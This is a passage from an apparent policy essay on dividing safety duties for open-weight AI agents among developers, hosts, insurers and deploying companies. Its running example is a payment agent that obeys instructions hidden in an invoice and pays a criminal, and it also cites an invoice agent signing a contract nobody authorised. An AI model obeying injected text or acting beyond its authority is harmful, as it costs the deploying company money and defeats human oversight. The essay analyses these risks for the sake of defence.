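A developer can also release a safety classifier, a second model that checks the first model's inputs or outputs. Mistral AI has released Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Casper and colleagues warn that anyone who has the weights can easily disable such filters. That is a serious weakness if the user is a criminal, but the wholesaler has good reason to keep the filter on.

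The wholesaler's difficulty is telling fraud from ordinary business. A rule that flags every document asking for a change of bank details would have caught the fake invoice. It would also flag genuine requests from suppliers that have changed banks, so someone in accounts would still have to check each one.

A developer that adds a filter to its own hosted service should state which of its test results depend on the filter. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 on the developer's service with the filter and on another host using the official weights without it. Agarwal also turned off the model's reasoning on the other host, so any difference between the results can't be attributed to the filter alone. A company that downloads Kimi K3 gets the weights without the filter, so it needs results for that version.

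### Reports, advisories and altered copies

People will keep finding flaws after release, and they need somewhere to report them. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Thinking Machines promises not to take legal action against researchers who report security flaws in good faith. The policy covers the company's systems, services and infrastructure, but excludes "model safety issues", which go to a separate email address. Such exclusions are common among AI companies. A researcher who found that Inkling followed instructions hidden in invoices could email the company, but could not count on the policy's legal protection.

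An outsider reported a flaw in Kimi K3 through a public discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. Moonshot seemed to have left some text markers from an older model in the software that converts text into numbers. Some ways of running that software turn these markers into numbers outside the range the model accepts, so anyone who typed one could crash the system. The outsider judged that the flaw could not be used to hijack the model, and suggested fixes. The discussion was useful to anyone running Kimi K3, but potential attackers could read it as soon as Moonshot could. Moonshot AI's licence gives an email address for questions about the licence itself.

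Other developers have revealed less about how they handle safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer a survey for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 review of AI companies. Their failure to answer is a poor sign, though they may still have ways to receive reports.

After confirming a flaw, a developer can publish an advisory that names the affected versions and suggests a temporary precaution, such as turning off one of the agent's tools. It can then release corrected weights. Z.AI, Moonshot and Thinking Machines don't appear to publish regular advisories for their weights, as Drupal does for its code. Companies that have fine-tuned the old weights may be slow to replace them, so the precaution may be the more valuable part of an advisory.

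A developer that also hosts its model has an extra source of warnings. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of hosted models to infer how people may be misusing downloaded ones. If Z.AI saw a new kind of prompt injection on its own service, it could describe the attack to everyone running the weights elsewhere.

Developers can also watch for altered public copies of their models. Hugging Face lists three fine-tuned versions of GLM-5.3 and 37 compressed ones. Z.AI could test the popular ones and warn users about any that had lost their safeguards. There may soon be more than it can test, since Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of versions of advanced models on the site with every guardrail deliberately removed. The wholesaler's version would never appear there, because it exists only on the wholesaler's machines.

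### Whether such duties would deter release

Some critics consider safeguards on open-weight models pointless because anyone can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove closed models' safeguards by fine-tuning, and that this is no reason for developers to omit them. The criticism is even weaker when the user is an honest company like the wholesaler, which wants its agent to refuse a criminal's instructions.

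A more serious worry is that developers would stop releasing weights, and companies like the wholesaler would then lose the option of keeping their data in-house. Williams and colleagues warn that rules on the original developers could make them too restrictive and stifle innovation. How likely developers are to stop releasing weights depends on the duty. They can estimate the cost of running a set of tests, publishing the results and answering reports, but a duty to compensate everyone harmed by any altered copy of the model would be far more likely to deter them, because they can't predict what it would cost. Product liability law governs whether a warning is already required.

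Thinking Machines and Z.AI both did extensive testing and still released their weights. They did so voluntarily, so their example doesn't show how a reluctant developer would respond to a legal requirement. A duty to publish known failures would also need to include a minimum set of tests, because otherwise developers could have less to publish by testing less.

Small developers may be unable to afford much testing. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier and recommend lighter measures for the rest. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers based on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that regulators choose the less burdensome of two equally effective tests, though researchers still have to work out which tests are equally effective.

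Tiers based on capability make sense for risks such as biological weapons, but they suit the wholesaler badly because it will probably run a small model. A small model can send 180,000 euros to the wrong account as easily as a large one. These duties would be better based on how widely people use a model and whether its developer promotes it for agents. A student who uploads an experiment would then have very few duties to users, while Alibaba would have to test a small Qwen model that thousands of businesses use, even if it were far less capable than the leading models.

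Publishing advisories would address developers' further objection that they cannot warn users they cannot identify. Drupal's security team already does this for software that anyone can download without registering. A model's developer could also let users leave an email address when they download the weights. The warnings would then reach any company that looks out for them. At the wholesaler, somebody would have to sign up, read the advisory and understand what it meant for the payment queue.

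## The view that hosts, suppliers and insurers should carry part of the work

The wholesaler can read its agent's logs but may employ nobody who understands them, and the developer's staff, who would understand them, cannot see them. Download platforms, cloud hosts, suppliers of agent software, managed security firms and insurers could take on part of the oversight. On this view, a duty should go to whoever is able to perform it, and these firms often have specialist staff, many customers to learn from and a contract with the company that can set out the work.

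Monitoring is more practical for a firm that serves many customers. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes about five full-time employees, which is a lot for a company of 600 with one agent. A security firm could share the same five people among fifty customers. If a hidden passage in an invoice fooled one customer's agent on Monday, the firm could search the other forty-nine customers' logs for it on Tuesday.

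### The 2024 map

In April 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, held a workshop on open models with the software platform GitHub. The resulting report, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, maps the organisations involved and divides 15 safety measures among them. It argues that people usually focus on developers and overlook those who adapt models, host them or build applications with them. It recommends, for example, that hosting services moderate the models they offer and set up channels for reporting incidents.

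The map omits insurers and managed security firms. It also leaves the wholesaler with most of the responsibility, because the wholesaler counts as adapter, application developer and user.

Later proposals rely more on intermediaries. Tse and colleagues call distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models "the main remaining levers" once a developer has released the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harms. This rule would presumably cover a cloud host that sells access to a model, but not a student who uploads one for free.

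### Download platforms

Hugging Face can see who uploads a model, what the model card contains and how often people download the files. It can remove a model or make it harder to find. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) describes how some models on the site are gated, so people must apply before they can download them. These applications could give a developer the list of users it needs to send out warnings.

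Partnership on AI accepts that a platform may be unable to monitor models once people download them and run them on their own machines. It adds that penalties tied to user accounts work better on those who upload models than on those who download them. Platforms also have reasons to refuse a larger role. Reviewing millions of models before publication would be slow, and Partnership on AI warns that such reviews could turn a neutral platform into a publisher.

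Warnings alone may not achieve much, because flagging a model does not remove it from software that already uses it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found references to them in 5,040 GitHub repositories. Some of that code may be abandoned, though, and only 136 of the models had served as the base for another fine-tuned model.

Platforms also lose track of the conditions that developers set. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly this happens. They collected data on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025, and extracted about a million links between models and the models built from them. They used a rule-based program to find licences that restrict use on ethical grounds, such as by banning surveillance or malware.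 In a test on 200 licences, the program found 91% of the restrictive ones, and 96% of the licences it marked as restrictive were marked correctly.

Xu and colleagues started from 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten successive adaptations, such as fine-tuning, compression or merging. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 adaptations, so it fell by about seven-eighths after four.

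Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could work out from public records which conditions applied to a model. An outsider could do this for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share was sometimes above half over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share first drops below 20% there. The name makes the first six steps sound safer than they are. A company that downloads a popular compressed version is probably only a step or two from the original, where the records are already poor.

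Licence conditions seem to persist better in ordinary software than in adapted models. Xu and colleagues followed a strict free-software licence, the GPL, through Python packages that depend on one another. Their index of how restrictive the licences were fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in two steps, then roughly levelled off. They attribute the difference to the fact that software packages name their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas people who adapt a model have to restate its conditions by hand. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ.

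A platform could improve matters, depending on which rule it enforces. In one simulation, models without licence information inherited their ancestors' conditions. Enforcing this rule on fewer than half of those models did not move the horizon, because many had no ancestor with clear conditions either. A rule that gave every such model a declared licence, restrictive by default, worked better. Enforcing it on half of them moved the horizon to 8.5 steps on average, and on three-quarters, to 19.8.

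Xu and colleagues point out that the restrictions may still bind people legally after they disappear from the records. Their study also covered rules on use, not safety warnings. But a warning on a model card also reaches later users only if whoever adapts the model copies it. A company that picked a stranger's compressed version might never see the developer's advice about hidden instructions.

Even the original conditions of use can be hard to find. Alibaba's model cards for Qwen do not mention its usage policy, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which searched more than 4.2 million cards on Hugging Face, recommends that platforms provide automated checks and documentation templates. A platform could add a compulsory field for known failures to its template with little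 effort, and an empty field would at least show the wholesaler that none had been reported.

### Cloud hosts and software suppliers

A cloud host sees every prompt and reply, so it has much more power than a download platform. Partnership on AI therefore wants cloud hosts to monitor use directly and enforce their terms. A host could, for example, notice the same hidden text in prompts from forty customers and block it.

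Competition gives hosts a reason not to take on oversight. In July 2026, Willison counted seven providers already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. Most charged the same price as Moonshot AI. When several hosts offer the same weights at the same price, a host will lose customers to the others if it blocks too many legitimate requests, or if it keeps logs for investigators when its customers want none kept.

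A supplier of agent software can prevent more than a host can, because it chooses the harness's default settings. It could have the harness hold payments to recently changed accounts unless the wholesaler deliberately turned that protection off. But extra confirmations make a product look slow in a demonstration, and the supplier may see nothing after installation unless the software sends data back.

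A supplier can also hide which model its customers depend on. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local server and reading the model's identifier, which contained "kimi-k2p5". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery.

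Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving it out had been a mistake. Cursor said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot AI did not object. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it said Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

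The supplier and the host therefore knew what was inside the product, but Cursor's customers, who included around 50,000 businesses according to The Decoder, did not. A customer that read about a flaw in Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to check Composer 2, and one with a policy against Chinese models could have broken it unknowingly. Cursor has since been open about the base model, and *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) names it in the first paragraph.

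Cursor's customers used a hosted product, but a company that installs a supplier's agent on its own servers could be in the same position. If suppliers are to take on part of the oversight, their contracts should at least name the base model and its version and require them to pass on the developer's warnings.

### Paying someone to watch

A managed security firm can monitor the logs a company sends it and block the actions the company allows it to block. Firms are beginning to offer this for agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money. A firm that pays for the attacks it misses has a strong reason to look for them. But unless a larger insurer backs Harbor, the $10 million it has just raised would cover only about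 fifty losses the size of the wholesaler's.

How far a customer can rely on such a service depends on the contract. "Monitoring" might mean that a person examines each alert within ten minutes, or that an email goes to an inbox that nobody checks on Sundays. The wholesaler would want the contract to state which actions the firm may block without asking, how fast it must respond and who tells the suppliers if their data leaks. It should also check the limit on the firm's liability. If that were one year's fees, the wholesaler might still bear most of a 180,000-euro loss.

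A security firm has reason to be cautious about blocking payments, because if it blocks a genuine one and a supplier stops deliveries, the wholesaler will blame the firm. It may also lack the right methods. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. That figure warrants some caution because it accompanies an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks. Still, a firm used to looking for stolen passwords would plausibly miss an agent that used its own valid permissions to pay a criminal.

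### Insurers

An insurer sees what each customer writes on the application form and what goes wrong across all its customers, but it normally doesn't see the agent or its logs. It can influence the company through the policy's terms, for example by covering payments to a supplier's new bank account only if someone has first phoned the supplier to confirm the change.

Many American insurers are instead withdrawing cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that, until recently, general policies often paid for losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as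 a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. This definition covers any language model an agent might use, open-weight or closed.

Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that by April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed to use ISO's generative AI exclusion forms or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. In August, no "admitted" (state-licensed) insurer yet offered replacement coverage, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, adds that exclusions are spreading to policies that cover professional mistakes, and that most customers have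 not checked.

These exclusions have limited relevance to the wholesaler because they are American forms, and general liability insurance mainly covers claims by other people, not money a company sends to a criminal. The wholesaler would look to its crime or cyber policy for the 180,000 euros. It should read the wording carefully, because the policy may cover fraud that deceives an employee but not fraud that deceives software.

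Insurers have good reason to hesitate, because one fault can produce many claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that approves a whole run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims at once. Open-weight models could cause the same problem across companies. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing 180,000 euros. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing 1.8 million euros, and will rarely see more than twenty. If all 1,000 companies run the same model and a single phrasing makes every copy fail, the average annual cost may be no higher, but the insurer could owe 180 million euros in one year.

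Lyons compares the exclusions with those for hacking twenty years ago. Insurers later built a large market in separate cyber policies, and they may do the same for AI once they have enough data on past losses to set prices.

### When there is no firm in between

The wholesaler has no cloud host or agent supplier, and Hugging Face's involvement ended when the wholesaler downloaded the model. The wholesaler could hire a security firm or buy insurance, but the companies that understand the risk least are the least likely to do so, so duties on intermediaries may miss the companies that most need help. The outside firm best placed to stop the fraud may be the wholesaler's bank, which could compare the supplier's name with the name on the new account. That check works whether a person or an agent ordered the payment.

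The company also gives up some privacy, though not necessarily all of it, when an outside firm monitors its agent. The wholesaler could keep the invoices and send the security firm only a record of the agent's actions, such as that it changed an account number at 10:02 and released 180,000 euros to that account at 10:06. The firm could raise an alarm from this record, but to find out which sentence in the invoice had fooled the model, its staff would have to examine the documents, perhaps on the wholesaler's premises.

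Hiring a security firm does not generally transfer the wholesaler's legal duties either, though a contract can oblige the firm to compensate the wholesaler. When more firms are involved, each is also more likely to assume that another is checking, and Partnership on AI itself warns that this can leave no one taking responsibility. The wholesaler would still need someone to confirm that the security firm receives the logs, answers its alerts and knows whom to call on a Sunday. That is a far smaller job than watching the agent, and the finance director could do it without knowing how a language model works.

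## How cloud responsibility frameworks divide the work

If several firms share the oversight of an agent, someone has to write down which firm does what. For years, cloud providers have had such documents, which they call shared responsibility models. AI companies and security bodies have begun to adapt them for AI.

The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides security between AWS and the customer. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which means protecting the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which means protecting whatever it puts there.

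### Where the line falls

The division depends on the service. A company that rents a virtual machine from AWS has to update the operating system, maintain the applications it installs and configure the firewall that AWS supplies. If it rents storage instead, AWS looks after the operating system too, and the company manages only its data, encryption options and permissions. If the wholesaler kept its supplier files in AWS's storage service and let anyone on the internet read them, the wholesaler, not AWS, would be responsible for the leak.

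The virtual machine is an example of rented infrastructure. Providers also sell platforms, on which customers build their own applications, and finished software such as Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* compares these services with a company's own data centre:

| Who secures it? | Own data centre | Rented infrastructure | Platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
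| Building and hardware | Company | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Company | Company | Provider | Provider |
| Applications | Company | Company | Company | Provider |
| Data, devices and accounts | Company | Company | Company | Company |

In cloud responsibility frameworks, whoever operates a layer secures it. This is Buytaert's argument from control, laid out as a table. A written division helps most with tasks that both the provider and the customer have to do, such as patching. AWS patches its own infrastructure, but a customer that rents a virtual machine has to patch the operating system on it, and without a written division each might expect the other to do it. AWS also gives customers compliance documents so they can check its part of the work.

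A company with its own data centre has no provider to share responsibility with, and Microsoft calls it "100 percent responsible". That would make the wholesaler responsible for everything its agent runs on. But Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* adds that such organisations "likely have unmet responsibilities" because they have little to spend on security. Microsoft sells cloud services, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the claim still fairly describes a wholesaler where nobody reads the agent's logs.

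### Adapting the model to AI

Microsoft's framework for AI has three layers. The platform layer runs the model and filters harmful inputs and outputs, the application layer connects the model to data and plugins, and the usage layer covers who may use the system and for what. Whoever performs a task is again responsible for it.

When a customer brings its own model to Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft provides the infrastructure, and the customer secures the model, the data and the application. Microsoft describes this customer as an organisation that builds its own models, but the wholesaler only fine-tuned a model that a developer had already trained. If responsibility goes to whoever performs the task, the developer should answer for the original training, but Microsoft divides responsibility only between itself and the customer.

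Microsoft recommends that companies start with finished software, move to a platform if that doesn't meet their needs, and build custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science, security, privacy and ethics. Although the finished software it recommends is its own Copilot, the advice is sensible. The wholesaler went against it by fine-tuning a model without that expertise.

OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), has a similar gap. It distinguishes agents that a platform manages from agents that a company manages on infrastructure it controls, but even the company-managed kind relies on a model provider to run the model and process the data. Neither category covers a company that itself runs the open-weight models OpenAI has released.

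The guide is more useful on the tasks that stay with the company in every arrangement. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that tries to renew an expiring subscription to document-signing software so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract, and no cloud host or developer could have known that. OpenAI concludes that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome".

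The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards, has a much more detailed division. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) is a spreadsheet of 243 control objectives, such as requirements for managing access or securing a model, with an owner for each. It uses five roles:

- The model provider develops, trains and distributes models.
- The orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to a company's systems.
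- The application provider builds the application.
- The AI customer uses it.
- The cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure.

The matrix therefore includes a role for a developer that releases weights and then has no further contact with users. The wholesaler would hold most of the other roles. But the Alliance designed the matrix for cloud-based AI, so a model in the wholesaler's own server room is at the edge of its scope. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) presents the current version, which has 247 objectives.

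In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance extended the matrix to agents, because agents act on their own, hand work to other agents, keep memories and use other organisations' tools. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) introduces the "Agent Owner", which is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does. The owner can delegate the work but not this accountability, so the wholesaler would answer for its agent even if a security firm monitored it. The wholesaler would also answer for the error if its agent passed a Polish invoice to a translation agent that misread the amount.

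The Alliance defines the owner as an "entity", which could be the whole company. Naming the wholesaler itself as the owner would change little, since most people would hold it accountable anyway. Naming one person within the company is more useful, because otherwise finance may assume that IT is watching the agent, while IT assumes that finance would notice a strange payment.

The developer keeps some responsibilities even when an agent has an Agent Owner. The owner is accountable for what the agent does, but cannot publish the results of tests that only the developer has run. If the agent makes a payment, for example, the company can be accountable for it, and the developer is still responsible for having warned the company about the model.

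### CoSAI's two answers

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group within the standards body OASIS. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its board approved on 26 May, divides the work into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. The central principle is that each component should have "exactly one accountable party". CoSAI wants to prevent the usual argument after an incident, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model.

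CoSAI illustrates the principle with a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the base model's vulnerability to such attacks and for listing its known weaknesses on the model card. The platform provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate, and the application developer for checking inputs and limiting the chatbot's access to data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying its own data, deciding what the chatbot can access and having a plan for handling incidents.

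This division would suit the wholesaler well. The developer would be responsible for how readily the model obeys hidden text and for telling users about it. The wholesaler would be responsible for letting the agent both change bank details and send payments. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), which summarizes the framework, also says that the model provider "owns" the base model's susceptibility. The framework gives model developers this responsibility even though employees of Anthropic and of Meta, which has released open weights, worked on it or reviewed it.

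CoSAI assigns responsibility differently when companies run their own models on rented infrastructure. Its first scenario is deploying "Llama, Mistral, or other open models". There the customer has "complete responsibility for model safety and security", must provide all the guardrails and monitoring, and is fully accountable for the model's behaviour. The customer is also accountable for the governance of training data, which the wholesaler has never seen.

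CoSAI's framework has no separate category for a company that uses its own machines. The closest category is rented infrastructure, but the wholesaler also does the work a cloud host would do. The matrix below applies CoSAI's division of responsibilities to the wholesaler, which built its own harness.

| Task | CoSAI's general tables and injection example | CoSAI's section on running your own model | Do they agree? |
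|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the agent may do | Wholesaler | Wholesaler | Yes |
| Limiting its access to tools and data | Wholesaler | Wholesaler | Yes |
| Monitoring its use | Wholesaler | Wholesaler | Yes |
| Reducing the base model's susceptibility to injection | Developer | Wholesaler | **Two answers** |
| Providing model safety systems | Developer | Wholesaler | **Two answers** |
| Filtering content | Developer | Wholesaler | **Two answers** |
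| Fine-tuning on past invoices | Developer, though the wholesaler does the work | Wholesaler | **Two answers** |
| Governing the training data | Developer | Wholesaler | **Two answers** |

Some of these rows have a clearly better answer. The developer of downloaded weights doesn't know that the wholesaler has fine-tuned them, so it can hardly be accountable for the result. The wholesaler can't govern training data that the developer assembled and may not disclose.

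The row on susceptibility is harder because it combines two tasks. The developer is best placed to make the model resistant to hidden instructions, measure how often it still follows them and publish the rate. Only the wholesaler can decide whether that rate is acceptable for an agent with access to the payment queue. Giving each task its own row would resolve most of the contradiction and let CoSAI keep its principle of one accountable party.

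Other frameworks already divide the work in a similar way. Microsoft makes customers accountable for mitigating the risk of prompt injection, even when Microsoft hosts the model. The Frontier Model Forum assigns developers ongoing work on defences against it. These roles are compatible because a developer can make an attack less likely to succeed while the customer limits what a successful attack can do.

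CoSAI departs from its principle in other places too. Its list of the evidence each party should keep has two accountable parties for three of the five layers. For the most autonomous agents, the supplier of the agent platform and the application developer share accountability. These exceptions matter little to the wholesaler when it fills both roles itself. The boundary between the wholesaler and the model's developer remains unclear, and that is the boundary the wholesaler most needs settled. After the 180,000 euros were lost, the developer could cite CoSAI's section on running your own model and the wholesaler could cite the injection example, leading to the dispute CoSAI wanted to prevent.

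When an accountable party fails, CoSAI also leaves liability, enforcement and remedies to regulation, contracts and companies' own policies. It advises organisations to cover these matters in their contracts with vendors, but the wholesaler may have no contract with the developer except a licence that disclaims liability. So even if CoSAI's framework made the developer accountable for the model's weakness, the framework alone would not give the wholesaler a claim to compensation.

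CoSAI's plan for adopting its framework takes more than a year and includes a committee with an executive sponsor and five other members, one for each layer. In an example table, an "Incident Commander" halts an unsafe agent in about ten seconds. A wholesaler with one agent will not set all this up, but it could adopt parts of it. For agents that act without approval, CoSAI recommends testing the kill switch every month or after each deployment. Someone in IT could do that in a few minutes and would find out whether stopping the agent also stops the payments it has already queued.

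The wholesaler would have more trouble collecting the evidence CoSAI wants from a model provider, such as red-team results, bias evaluations and documents about the training data. A large customer can refuse to sign a contract until the provider supplies it, but a company that downloads a model has to rely on what the developer has published. Mistral's card for Medium 3.5, for example, contains no safety results.

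### Where the comparison with the cloud breaks down

The head of a security company argues in *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece for Security Boulevard, that the cloud industry has already solved this problem in principle.

The article makes the customer responsible for designing and operating its agents, and the model provider responsible for infrastructure, platform safeguards and the integrity of the model. When the customer has downloaded the weights, the provider no longer supplies infrastructure or a platform, so its only remaining responsibility is the integrity of the model.

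The cloud model works because the provider runs the infrastructure. AWS has to keep patching its servers or its own business suffers, and customers benefit without doing anything. A developer that releases weights can stop working on them the next day, and every downloaded copy will keep running with the same flaws.

A cloud customer also has a contract and usually pays the provider every month. It can ask for an audit report, complain when the service fails and move elsewhere when the contract ends. The wholesaler pays the developer nothing and so has little influence over it. Payment doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. The Security Boulevard article reports that when the company's researchers found flaws in several AI tools, vendors almost always replied that problems such as prompt injection were outside the scope of their security programmes.

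The comparison works much better for a cloud host, which runs the model and has a contract with the company. But the host did not train the model, so it may know little more about the model's weaknesses than its customers do.

The operating system's maintainer, such as Microsoft for Windows, is the closest counterpart to a model developer in AWS's division, though AWS hardly mentions it. A customer that rents a virtual machine has to install the patches that the maintainer writes. As with Drupal, this duty makes sense only because somebody keeps publishing fixes.

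### What happened to Snowflake's customers

A large theft of data stored with Snowflake in 2024 shows how the cloud model can fail even when everyone knows who is responsible for what. Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. It offered multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but let customers decide whether to make it mandatory.

From about April 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to Snowflake customers' accounts, copied the data and demanded money. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the passwords came mainly from malware on computers that Snowflake did not own, and some had been stolen as early as November 2020. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified approximately 165 customers that might have been exposed.

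Mandiant traced every case it tracked to poor customer security, Computer Weekly reported, and found no breach of Snowflake's own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* lists the lack of multi-factor authentication first among the causes Mandiant identified. Mandiant was helping Snowflake with its investigation, so it was not neutral, but nobody seems to dispute that a stolen password was enough to get in.

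Under the rules of shared responsibility, the customers were at fault. They included Ticketmaster and Neiman Marcus, which are far larger than the wholesaler and could afford security staff. In August 2026 a Canadian man pleaded guilty to his part in the attacks, and Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026) reports that he also admitted stealing the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. Correctly dividing responsibility between two companies did nothing to protect the people whose records were stolen, because they could not turn on multi-factor authentication for the company that held them.

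Snowflake then stopped letting customers decide whether to require multi-factor authentication, making the change in stages. In October 2024, it made multi-factor authentication a default requirement for people using new accounts, which previously had no such built-in policy. According to its announcement, Snowflake then planned to extend the default to existing accounts in April 2025, override customers' own policies in August and block all password-only logins in November. The company presented the changes as part of a pledge to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, while Krebs on Security describes the tighter login rules as a response to the thefts.

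Snowflake had full control of its service but could not make the change immediately. Some customers had older applications that logged in with only a password, so Snowflake gave them a temporary exception. In May 2025, Snowflake announced that it would enforce the rule for people using its web interface, and referred customers to its documentation for the timing of later steps (Snowflake, 2025).

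The 165 Snowflake customers that may have been exposed show that many well-resourced companies will leave an important control off if it is optional, though the figure doesn't measure what share of all Snowflake's customers had done so. The wholesaler's payment check is also optional, and the wholesaler has fewer people who might think to turn it on.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that in the second half of 2025, the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use by attackers fell from weeks to days. Google concludes that organisations should rely more on automatic defences. Google sells such defences, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a company that checks for updates once a month will still be too late for an attack that starts within days.

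Snowflake was able to warn its customers because it knew who they were, and to change the rules for everyone because it ran the login page. No one could do either for the wholesaler. A developer of open weights usually cannot identify its users or change the rules for all of them. The defaults it sets before release matter more than a cloud provider's because it cannot tighten them later. These defaults include how cautious the model is, which settings the model card recommends, and whether the sample code for building an agent asks for approval before making a payment.

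Suppliers of harnesses and serving software are in a better position, because they release updates that many customers install. A harness could give every new agent read-only access until someone deliberately grants more. At the wholesaler, someone in accounts would then have had to give the agent permission to edit bank details, and the harness could have displayed a warning as they did so.

Multi-factor authentication suits nearly every company and takes each user a few seconds, so it is easier to make a default than some other controls. Holding payments to new accounts, for example, would suit the wholesaler but obstruct a property company that pays a different seller every time. The property company could turn the hold off. Some other companies will turn it off without good reason, but they will at least have had to choose to do so.

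## When the maker of a component is liable

CoSAI leaves compensation to contracts and the law. If the wholesaler wanted the model's developer to pay for part of its loss, a court would have to decide when the maker of a component must pay for harm caused by the whole system. Courts have often decided this question, mostly in cases about pumps, valves and asbestos. A European court would probably hear the wholesaler's case, since the wholesaler works in euros, but American judges have explained the problem in useful detail.

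### The American rule on components

Product liability in the US is mainly state law. Judges often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability covers components, and the Supreme Court of California's *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016) quotes it in full. A business that sells or distributes a component is liable for harm to people or property if "the component is defective in itself" and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially took part in building the component into the product, doing so made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

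The developer had no part in designing the wholesaler's agent, so a claim against it would depend on a defect in the model.

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what its maker intended, as with the wrong entry in Mistral's configuration file. It has a design defect if its design is unsafe, which might describe a model that readily obeys instructions hidden in documents. It has a warning defect if the maker failed to mention a danger it knew or should have known about. A warning defect would probably be the wholesaler's best complaint, because a maker can publish a failure rate much more easily than it can build a model that nobody can fool.

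According to the Restatement, the makers of sound components should be protected because they would otherwise have to inspect products they had no role in developing and review the decisions of the business already responsible for those products. This is close to Buytaert's argument that responsibility should follow control.

The protection did not apply in Ramos. Flavio Ramos worked in a metal foundry and developed a lung disease, which he blamed on fumes and dust from the metals, plaster, sand and limestone that various companies supplied. The suppliers argued that they had only provided materials for someone else's manufacturing. The court rejected this defence because Ramos said the materials themselves, rather than a finished product, had hurt him while he used them as the suppliers intended. He still had to prove that the materials were defective or that the suppliers should have warned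 him.

A developer that promotes its model for agents might face the same reply. The wholesaler used the model to read documents and call tools, which is what such a model is for. But the wholesaler also built the model into a larger system, and that system, not the model alone, could change a bank account and then pay it. A court could reasonably see the agent as a finished product.

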